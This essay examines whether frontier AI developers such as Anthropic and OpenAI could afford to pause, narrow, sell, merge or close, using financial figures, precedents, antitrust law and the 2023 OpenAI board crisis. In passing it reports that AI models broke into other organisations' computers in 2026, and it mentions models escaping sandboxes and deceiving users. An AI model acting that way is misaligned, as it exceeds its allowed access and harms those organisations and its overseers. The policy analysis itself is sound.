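| It cancels SpaceXAI by mid-2027 | 44 months | 36 months |
| It sheds half of all its computing bills from the start | About $114 billion left at the end of 2030 | About $30 billion left at the end of 2030 |

The second row assumes that the published schedule includes the full SpaceXAI contract and that cancelling it would save about $70 billion. The third row uses a more optimistic assumption, because most of the suppliers would have to agree.

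In the first row, raising the rate at which customers leave from 3% to 10% a month makes Anthropic run out of money only seven months sooner. Anthropic signed contracts sized for a much bigger company, so its bills exceed its revenue even before any customers leave, and it would eventually run out of money if it stayed at its present size.

Anthropic could clearly afford to pause for a year. Even with fast losses and every contract in force, it would end 2027 with about $159 billion. Its share price might fall a long way, and it would be smaller when it resumed, but it would not be bankrupt. A year-long pause is therefore still a way for Anthropic to avoid the failure it says it fears, and its financial argument against pausing is weak.

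A permanent halt is harder. The company would have two or three years to bring its computing bills down to the size of its remaining business. It couldn't wait until the last month, because a company can be insolvent well before it runs out of money if it plainly can't pay what it will owe. But the cuts would be worth making. If Anthropic paid only for the computers it needed to serve customers, and kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue as it did in early 2026, it could cover $1 billion a month of other costs with revenue of about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of the October rate. It would also have to stop losing customers eventually, or keep cutting staff as customers left.

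### Could it get out of the contracts?

A supplier with a contract worth $110 billion has no obvious reason to give it up unless the customer would otherwise go bankrupt. In that case, the supplier may prefer a large payment now and the freedom to rent the computers to someone else. It would be well placed to rent them out again if Anthropic is right that "the availability of compute" is the main limit on the supply of advanced AI.

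Two things could make this harder. Many of the chips are TPUs, which Google designs for AI. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports a ratings agency's view that TPUs are riskier to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. The market may also be weakening. In early December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) linked to another of its reports, about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

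Anthropic could delay some bills, but the borrowing would be expensive. According to UA.News, it may pay Broadcom up to $42 billion of certain lease payments in convertible notes instead of cash. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, which a company that had stopped training might well do.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases like Broadcom's, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026, and the company has since signed for far more. It was still enlarging its contracts in October, a month after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. A company that knows it may have to stop can ask for shorter terms or a right to cancel, as Anthropic did with SpaceXAI. Anthropic chose to take on these commitments, so they are a weak excuse for not stopping.

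### OpenAI's weaker position

OpenAI does not publish accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from journalists' unnamed sources and from presentations to investors. These figures are rougher than Anthropic's, but they suggest that OpenAI would find it harder to leave the frontier and stay solvent.

Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports OpenAI's revenue as about $10 billion in the third quarter and forecasts about $35 billion for the year. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cites the Financial Times for an operating loss of $13.5 billion that quarter. These figures imply quarterly expenses of around $23.5 billion, so OpenAI would have had to cut its spending by more than half to break even. Giving up training and research might achieve that if they account for most of the spending,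 but nobody outside the company knows whether they do.

The Information expects OpenAI to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware France, so on those figures it could continue without changing course for about two and a half years. Its plans assume very fast growth. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, and a company that had stopped making frontier models could hardly expect such growth.

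OpenAI has also planned to buy more computing than it told investors at the start of the year. Stan (2026) compares its February and July figures in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI may be able to drop some of these plans more easily than a signed contract. Meanwhile, investors have become harder to persuade. Tom's Hardware France reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had raised only about $15 billion.

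One advantage for OpenAI is that many people use ChatGPT for letters, recipes and homework, and may not notice which model is answering. They would probably leave more slowly than software companies that compare models every month. But most of them pay nothing, so OpenAI loses money on them unless it can earn enough from advertising. On this evidence, OpenAI could afford a pause of several months, but it is unclear whether it could afford to narrow permanently.

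### Companies that gave up the race

Several smaller developers have stopped trying to build frontier models. Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its roughly 70 staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection's investors made a small profit. The company went on to sell AI tools to businesses, and its new chief executive said later that year that it was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

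Adept, which was building AI to operate ordinary office software, made a similar deal with Amazon in June 2024. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its staff, and licensed its technology. Adept said that continuing to build its own large models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. The remaining company was small and had a much narrower product.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, lost its founders to Google in August 2024 in a deal worth about $2.7 billion. It stopped pretraining its own large models and built its product on models that other companies had released openly. It kept around 20 million monthly users. Of the four companies described here, it comes closest to showing that people will stay with a product they like after its maker stops competing at the frontier.

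Aleph Alpha, a German developer that politicians had once presented as Europe's answer to OpenAI, changed its business in 2024 without a deal of this kind. It turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI models, including those of other developers. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business by itself.

These companies left because they couldn't afford to keep up, and none of them was in the lead. They had no computing contracts on Anthropic's scale, so they could shrink without first settling hundreds of billions of dollars in bills. They also had very little revenue, whereas Anthropic takes in more each week than Inflection raised in 2023. They show that a company can leave the frontier without closing, but at three of the four, much of the talent moved straight to a richer developer and continued its work there.

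### Are the existing models safe enough to keep selling?

A company that narrows stops adding to the danger from more capable models, but its existing models can still do harm. In 2026, existing Claude models broke into three organisations. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that an "expansion of use cases" could increase the risk of harm, as could developing more advanced models. A narrowed company short of money would be under pressure to find more uses for the models it had.

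Character.AI's experience also suggests that leaving the frontier doesn't make a product safe. Families sued the company over harm to their children, including teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with its characters. The best-known of these deaths came before the Google deal, but Character.AI kept offering minors open-ended conversations until November 2025, more than a year after the deal.

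An old model can also help to build a new one. CNN Chile reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. If Anthropic stopped training new models but sold that same model to a rival such as Meta, it would still be speeding up the rival's training. Anthropic could refuse to sell to frontier developers, but it would lose some of its best customers.

A company that narrows its business can withdraw its most dangerous models as well as stop making new ones. Anthropic has shown that it can withdraw models, at least temporarily. Hindustan Times reports that in June 2026 it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks while it reworked their safeguards. It still made its first operating profit that quarter, although its rapid growth could easily have offset a few bad weeks.

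A company that had stopped growing would lose customers faster if it withdrew its best models, perhaps at about the 10% a month assumed above. It would also have to keep paying people to guard the old models' weights and watch for misuse, even as revenue fell. Anthropic could afford this for at least two years. A developer with less cash might not earn enough from the models it could safely sell to stay open.

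## Would selling or merging put the technology in safer hands?

A developer that can't afford to shrink could transfer its models and staff to an owner that can. If the new owner ran them more carefully, the deal could answer both the financial and the protective arguments for carrying on. A founder might reply that no suitable buyer exists, but that depends on what would make a buyer suitable.

### What makes an owner safer?

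A buyer's stated intentions are weak evidence that the technology would be safer in its hands, because every frontier developer says it cares about safety. Better evidence comes from how much pressure the buyer would be under to race, how well it could guard the technology, and who could stop it if it behaved badly.

Financial pressure is probably the most important factor in whether a new owner would be safer. A company that must keep raising money by promising better models will find reasons to train them. A safer owner could leave the models as they are for two years and still pay its staff.

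Safeguards include protecting model weights from theft, testing for dangerous behaviour and noticing when a model escapes its sandbox. The present owners have not set a very high standard, since models at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. But an inexperienced buyer could easily do worse. A wildlife charity, for example, would feel no pressure to race but would not know how to keep a foreign intelligence service out.

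Control is accountable if someone outside the owner's management can find out what the owner is doing and make it stop. Otherwise the public is relying on the buyer to keep the same intentions and the same chief executive.

### Who could qualify?

A rival developer has the necessary skills, but it is in the same race. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for much of the rush towards more powerful models. If either bought the other, it would gain researchers and computers that it could use to develop models faster.

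A large technology company is under less financial pressure than a standalone AI firm. Google can pay for AI research out of advertising revenue, so it doesn't need to impress investors with a new model every few months. But it may still race because it fears a rival's AI will take its customers.

Google's purchase of DeepMind is the best test of whether a sale puts the technology in safer hands. Google bought the small London laboratory in 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to news reports. DeepMind's founders asked for safety conditions, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, later said the terms ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

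For years, outsiders knew little about the ethics board. DeepMind's leaders also tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reports that Hassabis told staff that year that the effort was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Fudzilla (2021) adds that the board included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder who had moved to Google, and that DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join. Google was therefore largely supervising itself, though DeepMind had some say.

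The restriction on military use fared worse. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying, as a researcher at the company, to stop Google from signing an AI contract with the Pentagon. About 250 colleagues signed his petition, and he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Google signed anyway that spring. By Turner's account, the deal contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He resigned over it, so he is not neutral, and he admits that readers can't verify his account of private conversations. The 2014 contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke its terms or the parties had dropped them, but either way they did not prevent the Pentagon deal 12 years later.

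A non-profit has no shareholders, but it still needs money, which is why OpenAI's charity took on investors. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI said the new wording served the same goal. The charity holds a warrant that will give it extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the company's original plans, warns in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant gives the charity a reason to prefer speed. A non-profit would be a safer owner if it had enough money of its own to turn investors away.

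A government could afford that, and voters and courts can hold it to account, at least when it acts in the open. But governments compete with each other. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down because he thinks China would get ahead. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, his administration punished it by labelling it a supply chain risk and telling federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026). Selling Anthropic to that government would free it from shareholder pressure, but the company could then no longer refuse such demands.

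### A mandate to sell less

Canadian public health campaigners have worked out in some detail how a dangerous industry could change owners. In *Curing the Addiction to Profits*, Callard, Thompson and Collishaw (2005) argued that cigarette companies would always try to defeat health policies because they exist to make money by selling cigarettes. They proposed that the government buy the companies, by agreement or by law, and transfer the supply of tobacco to a body with a legal duty to reduce smoking. This body could be a public agency, a private non-profit or a licensing commission. Workers would keep making cigarettes, at least at first, but their new managers would tell them to help customers quit.

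Callard and colleagues overstate how far the law forces directors to pursue profit, but their proposal is useful because it changes the organisation's purpose as well as its owner. Public ownership alone would have achieved little, since China's state tobacco monopoly is the world's largest cigarette maker. A government that bought an AI developer in order to beat another country would make the same mistake of relying on a change of owner alone.

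The plan also had a geographical limit. *Daring to dream*, a study of how New Zealand's policy-makers, journalists and health workers reacted to ideas for ending smoking, left out the option of a non-profit tobacco industry because nearly all of the country's tobacco is imported. Similarly, the US government could buy OpenAI and order it to slow down, but it couldn't buy a developer in China whose owners refused to sell.

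### The price problem

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $1,000 billion if it keeps racing, because investors expect its future models to earn far more than its present ones. If it stopped frontier training and sold only its existing models, it would be worth $250 billion. The owners look for a safer buyer and insist that the buyer make a binding promise not to race.

A buyer who means to keep that promise will offer about $250 billion, because that is what the business is worth without racing. If a buyer pays $1,000 billion, it will need the profits from racing to get its money back.

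Offers in between are also suspicious. Suppose a bidder offers $600 billion and promises not to race. If it can only make back the amount above $250 billion by getting out of the promise later, it must think it has about a 47% chance of doing so, because $250 billion plus 47% of the $750 billion that racing would add is roughly $600 billion.

A buyer can have innocent reasons for a higher bid. A software company might sell the models to its existing customers, which would make the business worth $350 billion to that company. A government or foundation might pay more than the business will ever earn because it values reducing the risk. But ordinary commercial buyers won't pay as much for a company that can't race as they would for one that can.

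When founders say that no safe buyer exists, they may mean that no safe buyer will pay full price. If there really is no safe buyer, they can't sell safely, but if one would pay $250 billion, they can, and the argument is about whether they should have to accept the lower price.

The owners would lose the same $750 billion if they kept the company and stopped racing themselves, so the buyer doesn't cause the loss. The figure measures what investors think the race is worth to them and leaves out the harm the race might do to everyone else. If the law made developers pay for the harm they caused, racing would be less profitable and the loss would be smaller. Callard and colleagues thought that Canada's tobacco companies might cost anything from nothing to 15 billion Canadian dollars to buy, partly because all of them faced major lawsuits.

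A buyer who didn't intend to race might offer even less for a real developer. Anthropic has promised to buy about $900 billion of computing. Such a buyer would have little use for most of it, and would deduct the cost of getting out of those contracts from its offer. The offer might then be negative, meaning Anthropic would have to pay the buyer to take the company.

Companies sometimes pay another firm to take over a business. Uber spent years developing self-driving cars, and one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The following year, investors put $1 billion into its self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Toyota's law firm, Debevoise (2020). In December 2020 Uber handed the unit and $400 million in cash to Aurora, a smaller company that specialised in self-driving vehicles, and received a 26% stake in Aurora (Tech Brew, *Uber Offloads Self-Driving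 and Flying Taxi Units*, 2020). The deal valued the unit at about $4 billion, 45% less than the year before.

A frontier developer could use the same structure to fund a careful owner. It could give a non-profit its models, some of its researchers and enough cash to guard the weights for many years. Anthropic had roughly $250 billion after its share sale, so it could afford a generous endowment if it first settled with its suppliers.

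However, Aurora announced the deal as a way to speed up development, and Uber was not trying to slow the technology down. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) described the combined company as a larger competitor to Waymo, the leader in the field. Uber's chief executive joined Aurora's board, and Uber stood to profit if Aurora succeeded. An AI developer that took shares in a buyer that kept racing would stop doing the dangerous work itself but would still make money from it.

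### What do the owners owe to investors and staff?

The founders would bear only part of the $750 billion loss. Much of it would fall on pension funds, employees who took shares as part of their pay, and people who bought into a company like Anthropic at its listing. Directors are entrusted with these people's money and shouldn't give it away as they might their own. If an ordinary company decides to sell itself for cash, the law may require its directors to take the highest bid.

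A board's duties to investors should affect how it conducts a sale. It should take the best offer it can get from a safe buyer, and it shouldn't give up hundreds of billions of dollars for a trivial gain in safety. But investors have no right to make money by exposing strangers to a serious risk of death, so directors have no right to do it on their behalf. Directors have to protect other people from that risk, even if investors lose their whole investment.

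Employees deserve more sympathy than most investors, because their savings and their jobs may depend on the same company. The seller could use part of the sale price to help them. Setting aside $10 billion of the $250 billion would give 5,000 employees $2 million each.

### Musk's bid for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the charity that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring in which the charity would give up much of its control in return for a stake in the business. Press reports had valued that stake at around $30 billion.

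OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the bid an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition, according to CBS News' *OpenAI unanimously rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion takeover bid*. A lawyer for OpenAI wrote that the proposal did not serve the charity's mission. Another lawyer, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*, said that it was not up to a competitor to decide what served that mission.

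TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company* reports that the board also doubted the offer was genuine because it came with "numerous conditions". Musk had said he would withdraw it if OpenAI stopped converting to a for-profit company. Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI accused him of contradicting himself, since he was suing it on the ground that nobody could transfer its assets for private gain.

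The OpenAI board's refusal to sell to Elon Musk seems reasonable. Musk said he wanted OpenAI to be open and focused on safety again, but he also owned xAI, which was racing to build its own frontier models. Buying OpenAI would have given him a second developer, and he had no obvious reason to slow either one down.

Because OpenAI's board ran a charity, it didn't have to take the best price. Fortune (2025) explains that it could reject an owner it thought bad for the mission. For the same reason, it could have accepted a low price from a safer owner, so a duty to investors didn't prevent it from selling to one. The board's reasons for refusing Musk's bid were mostly objections to Musk, but saying OpenAI was "not for sale" would rule out every other buyer too, and a board that takes that view can't claim to have looked for a safer owner and failed to find one.

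### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI once promised to give way to a safer developer without being paid. In its 2018 Charter, it worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

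Desmarais reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside, because its new statement of principles leaves out the promise to do so. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that there will be periods when OpenAI has to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further.

But leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't necessarily cancel it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Altman's statement. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had required OpenAI's new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as its principles. According to the group Not For Private Gain, a Delaware official called this "one of the key concessions". The group points out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding. So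 the promise stands, but it would be hard to enforce.

OpenAI could also easily avoid this commitment, because it decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI. If two developers are level, each can say that the other isn't ahead. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, which gives its leaders a reason to keep going. OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the condition. Its board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, just after dismissing Altman, but the two companies did not merge.

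Still, the promise makes it harder for OpenAI to call giving way to a competitor unthinkable. Anthropic has at least as good a claim as anyone to be the kind of project the Charter describes. If Altman came to believe that Anthropic would probably build AGI within two years and before OpenAI, he would have to start helping it or explain why it didn't qualify.

### Would a merger slow the race?

A merger might help even if neither company were safer than the other, because rivalry makes developers hurry. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

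Suppose developers A and B are level and C is six months behind them. If either A or B pauses for three months, the other pulls ahead, so both are reluctant to pause. If they merge, the combined company can pause for three months and still be three months ahead of C.

However, the merged company might not use the time. It could combine both companies' computers and researchers in a bigger training run and finish sooner. C might also feel more desperate and take more risks. A merger therefore reduces the danger only if the people in charge want to slow down, or somebody can make them.

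The merger of xAI into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 shows how little a merger can change. Musk was chief executive of both companies, as Gerut (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, and he wanted to put AI data centres in space. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX paid entirely in stock, giving xAI's investors 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026).

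SpaceX hadn't been building frontier models, so the merger didn't change the number of companies racing to build them. The same man was in control, and he now had a richer company to fund the work. The combined business went on to rent a huge amount of computing to Anthropic while continuing to develop its own models, so if anything, the merger helped two developers go faster.

Merging two leading developers would also concentrate power. Altman writes in *Our principles* that a handful of companies might control superintelligence, an outcome he wants to prevent. If one company had by far the best AI, its customers would have no good alternative, and governments might depend on it too heavily to regulate it. A merger that reduced the risk of an accident could make it easier for a few people to abuse the technology.

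### Competition law

American law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the authorities can ask a court to block them. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would be an obvious target because they compete for many of the same customers. The companies would also have to keep operating independently while the authorities examined the deal. Each could choose to slow down during those months, but an agreement to slow down together might be illegal.

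Two AI companies that wanted to merge probably couldn't save the deal by arguing that competition made them reckless. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The case concerned an agreement rather than a merger, but a judge would probably be just as unreceptive to the same argument for a merger.

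A company close to bankruptcy has a better chance of getting a merger approved. Under the failing-firm defence, the authorities may accept the merger if the company shows that it can't pay its debts or reorganise, and that it has tried in good faith to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition. This is another no-alternative condition. Anthropic could not use the defence because it has billions in cash.

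Developers already face a lawsuit over much looser cooperation than a merger. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. InfoCom reports a related criticism from Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere. He thinks the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write everyone else's rules.

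Congress was considering a narrow exemption that would let developers share information about threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The exemption would not have authorised a merger. Companies also would not need to merge to check each other's work. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models.

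These laws are a serious obstacle to a merger between leading developers, and a company can legitimately cite them as a reason not to merge. They are much less of an obstacle to a sale to a non-profit or a government with no competing AI business. A developer therefore isn't justified in ruling out every sale just because the authorities would block a sale to its biggest rival.

### Can a seller bind the buyer?

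A seller can write conditions into the contract, such as bans on training a model above a certain size, selling to the military, or reselling the company without permission. These conditions often fail because those with the power to enforce them no longer want to. The seller has been paid, and its founders may now work for the buyer, as DeepMind's did. The public, which the conditions are meant to protect, usually can't sue because it isn't a party to the contract.

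Vague conditions are even weaker. A buyer that promises to have an ethics board can keep that promise by filling the board with its own executives. A limit on the computing power used for training is easier to check, although the parties would have to revise it as methods improved.

Financial penalties may not be enough either. In the example above, the buyer could gain $750 billion by breaking its promise and racing. If it expected a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 trillion to deter it. That is more than the whole company is worth, so the buyer could never pay it. The seller therefore needs to give somebody the power to stop the training directly.

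OpenAI's restructuring provides a partial model. The attorneys general imposed 20 requirements and can sue if the company breaks them. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any change of control, and they can hire experts at its expense to examine the deal. The attorneys general are independent of OpenAI, and their offices will outlast its current directors. But they cannot easily tell whether a training run is dangerous, and a future attorney general may have other priorities.

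A seller could give an independent trust a special share in the company. The trust would need the right to inspect the computers and veto large training runs, enough money to hire its own engineers, and trustees whom the buyer couldn't appoint or dismiss. The seller could also hold back part of the technology until the buyer had built the safeguards it promised.

None of this would bind the researchers, who could take much of what they knew to a developer that was still racing.

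## What would closing the company achieve, and what would it cost?

An owner that finds no safe buyer can still close the company. Closing ends the company's own dangerous work, which a sale can't guarantee. But much of what a frontier developer can do depends on files, computers, research and people that will remain after it closes, and rivals would want all of them.

### How a developer would close

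Suppose the board of a large developer decides to close the company over a year. It can stop training on the first day, because that needs no shareholder vote. Engineers would halt the runs in progress and delete the checkpoints, which are saved copies of an unfinished model, because a rival that obtained one could finish the model itself. The company should secure its systems before it announces the closure, since thieves and recruiters will learn from the announcement that the people guarding the models are about to lose their jobs.

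Customers need longer, because a hospital that uses the company's model to summarise patients' records could be in serious trouble if the model were withdrawn overnight. The company would therefore keep its existing models running for some months while customers moved. Most of them would probably take their spending to another frontier developer. At the rate Anthropic reported for the end of October 2026, its customers alone would bring rivals $81 billion a year. Rivals could also use those months for distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. To limit this, the company could refuse new customers, cap each existing customer's usage, and help as many as possible to switch to small specialised models.

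The company then has to pay its creditors before its shareholders. Anthropic had roughly $250 billion after its share sale and computing commitments of about $900 billion. Its suppliers could rent most of the computers to someone else, which should reduce what they can claim, but they might still be owed more than Anthropic has. If so, a bankruptcy court would probably get involved, and whoever managed the company's assets would have to raise money for the creditors. The model weights would be among the most valuable assets left to sell, and a rival would probably bid the most for them.

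If a closing company destroys its model weights while it owes money it can't pay, creditors may sue the directors for wasting a valuable asset, but if it waits, it may lose the power to destroy the weights. A board that wants to close the company safely should therefore settle with suppliers while the company still has plenty of cash, and have them agree in the settlement that the weights will be destroyed.

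A closing developer can easily erase its own copies of the weights, but finding every other copy is harder. Amazon and Google, for instance, sell access to Claude from their own data centres. The developer would need the right to have copies held by other companies deleted, and an independent engineer to check the deletion.

There are also reasons to keep a copy of the weights. Safety researchers may want to study a model that behaved dangerously. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. If Anthropic closed, that promise would end, but the reasons for it would remain. A closing company could leave one encrypted copy with a custodian and divide the key among several people, although a thief might still steal it or a government might demand it.

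Destroying the weights would set back frontier AI only briefly. If the company's best model is three months ahead of everyone else's, rivals will have something as good in about three months. The delay would be longer if the company has an unreleased model that is much further ahead.

If a company closes, its computers go back to the suppliers, who will rent them to whoever pays most. Suppose five developers each have a fifth of the computing available for frontier training. If one closes and the others divide its share equally, each gains 25% more computing. The company could instead release its computers in stages and let medical or safety researchers use them in the meantime. Anthropic's computing bills should average about $9 billion a month over the next few years, so keeping all its computers for another six months might cost about $54 billion.

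The company's unpublished research could also help rivals. The company could publish its safety work, such as methods for catching a model that deceives its users, and destroy the rest. But safety work and capability work are hard to separate. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, partly to make the systems safer. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a program that predicted text into ChatGPT. Someone would therefore have to check each paper before publication for ways a rival could use it.

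Much of the best research is in the researchers' heads, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The company could instead pay people to do something else. If 500 researchers know the most important methods, paying each of them $5 million a year to work at a safety institute for two years would cost $5 billion, which a company with Anthropic's cash could afford. Some would refuse because competitors might offer more. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. But methods in this field go out of date quickly, so even a two-year delay would make much of what those who accepted know less useful to a rival.

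### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

No frontier developer has closed in this way. The closest test came when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and most of the staff threatened to leave. Several people involved have since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

On Friday 17 November, four of the directors voted to dismiss Altman, but they were not trying to close the company. They relied partly on a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A third, Helen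 Toner, wrote soon afterwards that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and by Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, already had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and any staff who followed them. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop them from starting a competitor or going to Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft was also prepared to take over the shares employees would leave behind. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* puts the cost at about $25 billion and attributes the estimate to an OpenAI co-founder, while The American Bazaar attributes a similar figure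 to Microsoft.

That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people who said the board had asked Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and combining the companies, and that he declined both. Sutskever, however, testified in October 2025 that he did not know which side had made the first approach (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He recalled a call on which Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and said the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive.

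In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, Toner denied arranging the call and disagreed that the others supported a merger. So it isn't clear how seriously the board considered merging. But neither version suggests that anyone had worked out how to merge before the board dismissed Altman, which may be why the idea was dropped within days.

Toner made her best-known remark at a meeting between OpenAI's directors and executives. According to Sutskever, the executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. She later told the *Wall Street Journal* that she had been responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer. According to The Decoder, her point was that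 the charity's mission did not by definition require the profit-making arm.

This was correct as a statement about OpenAI's purpose. Under its Charter, OpenAI also fulfills its mission if its work helps others build AGI that benefits humanity. Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission, although in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". Destroying OpenAI might not have made anyone safer, though, because Microsoft was by then offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

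In an open letter to the board, the staff quoted Toner's remark as evidence that the directors were unfit to oversee the company. They threatened to join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the whole board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone (quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press (in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) could not confirm that all the signatures were genuine. Sutskever, who had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, signed too.

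Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer had "changed the calculus for us". The offer made the threat to leave more believable and gave Altman more leverage, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Mira Murati, briefly chief executive after Altman's dismissal, testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The board took Altman back five days after dismissing him. Sutskever told the court that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Nadella had a say in who replaced them.

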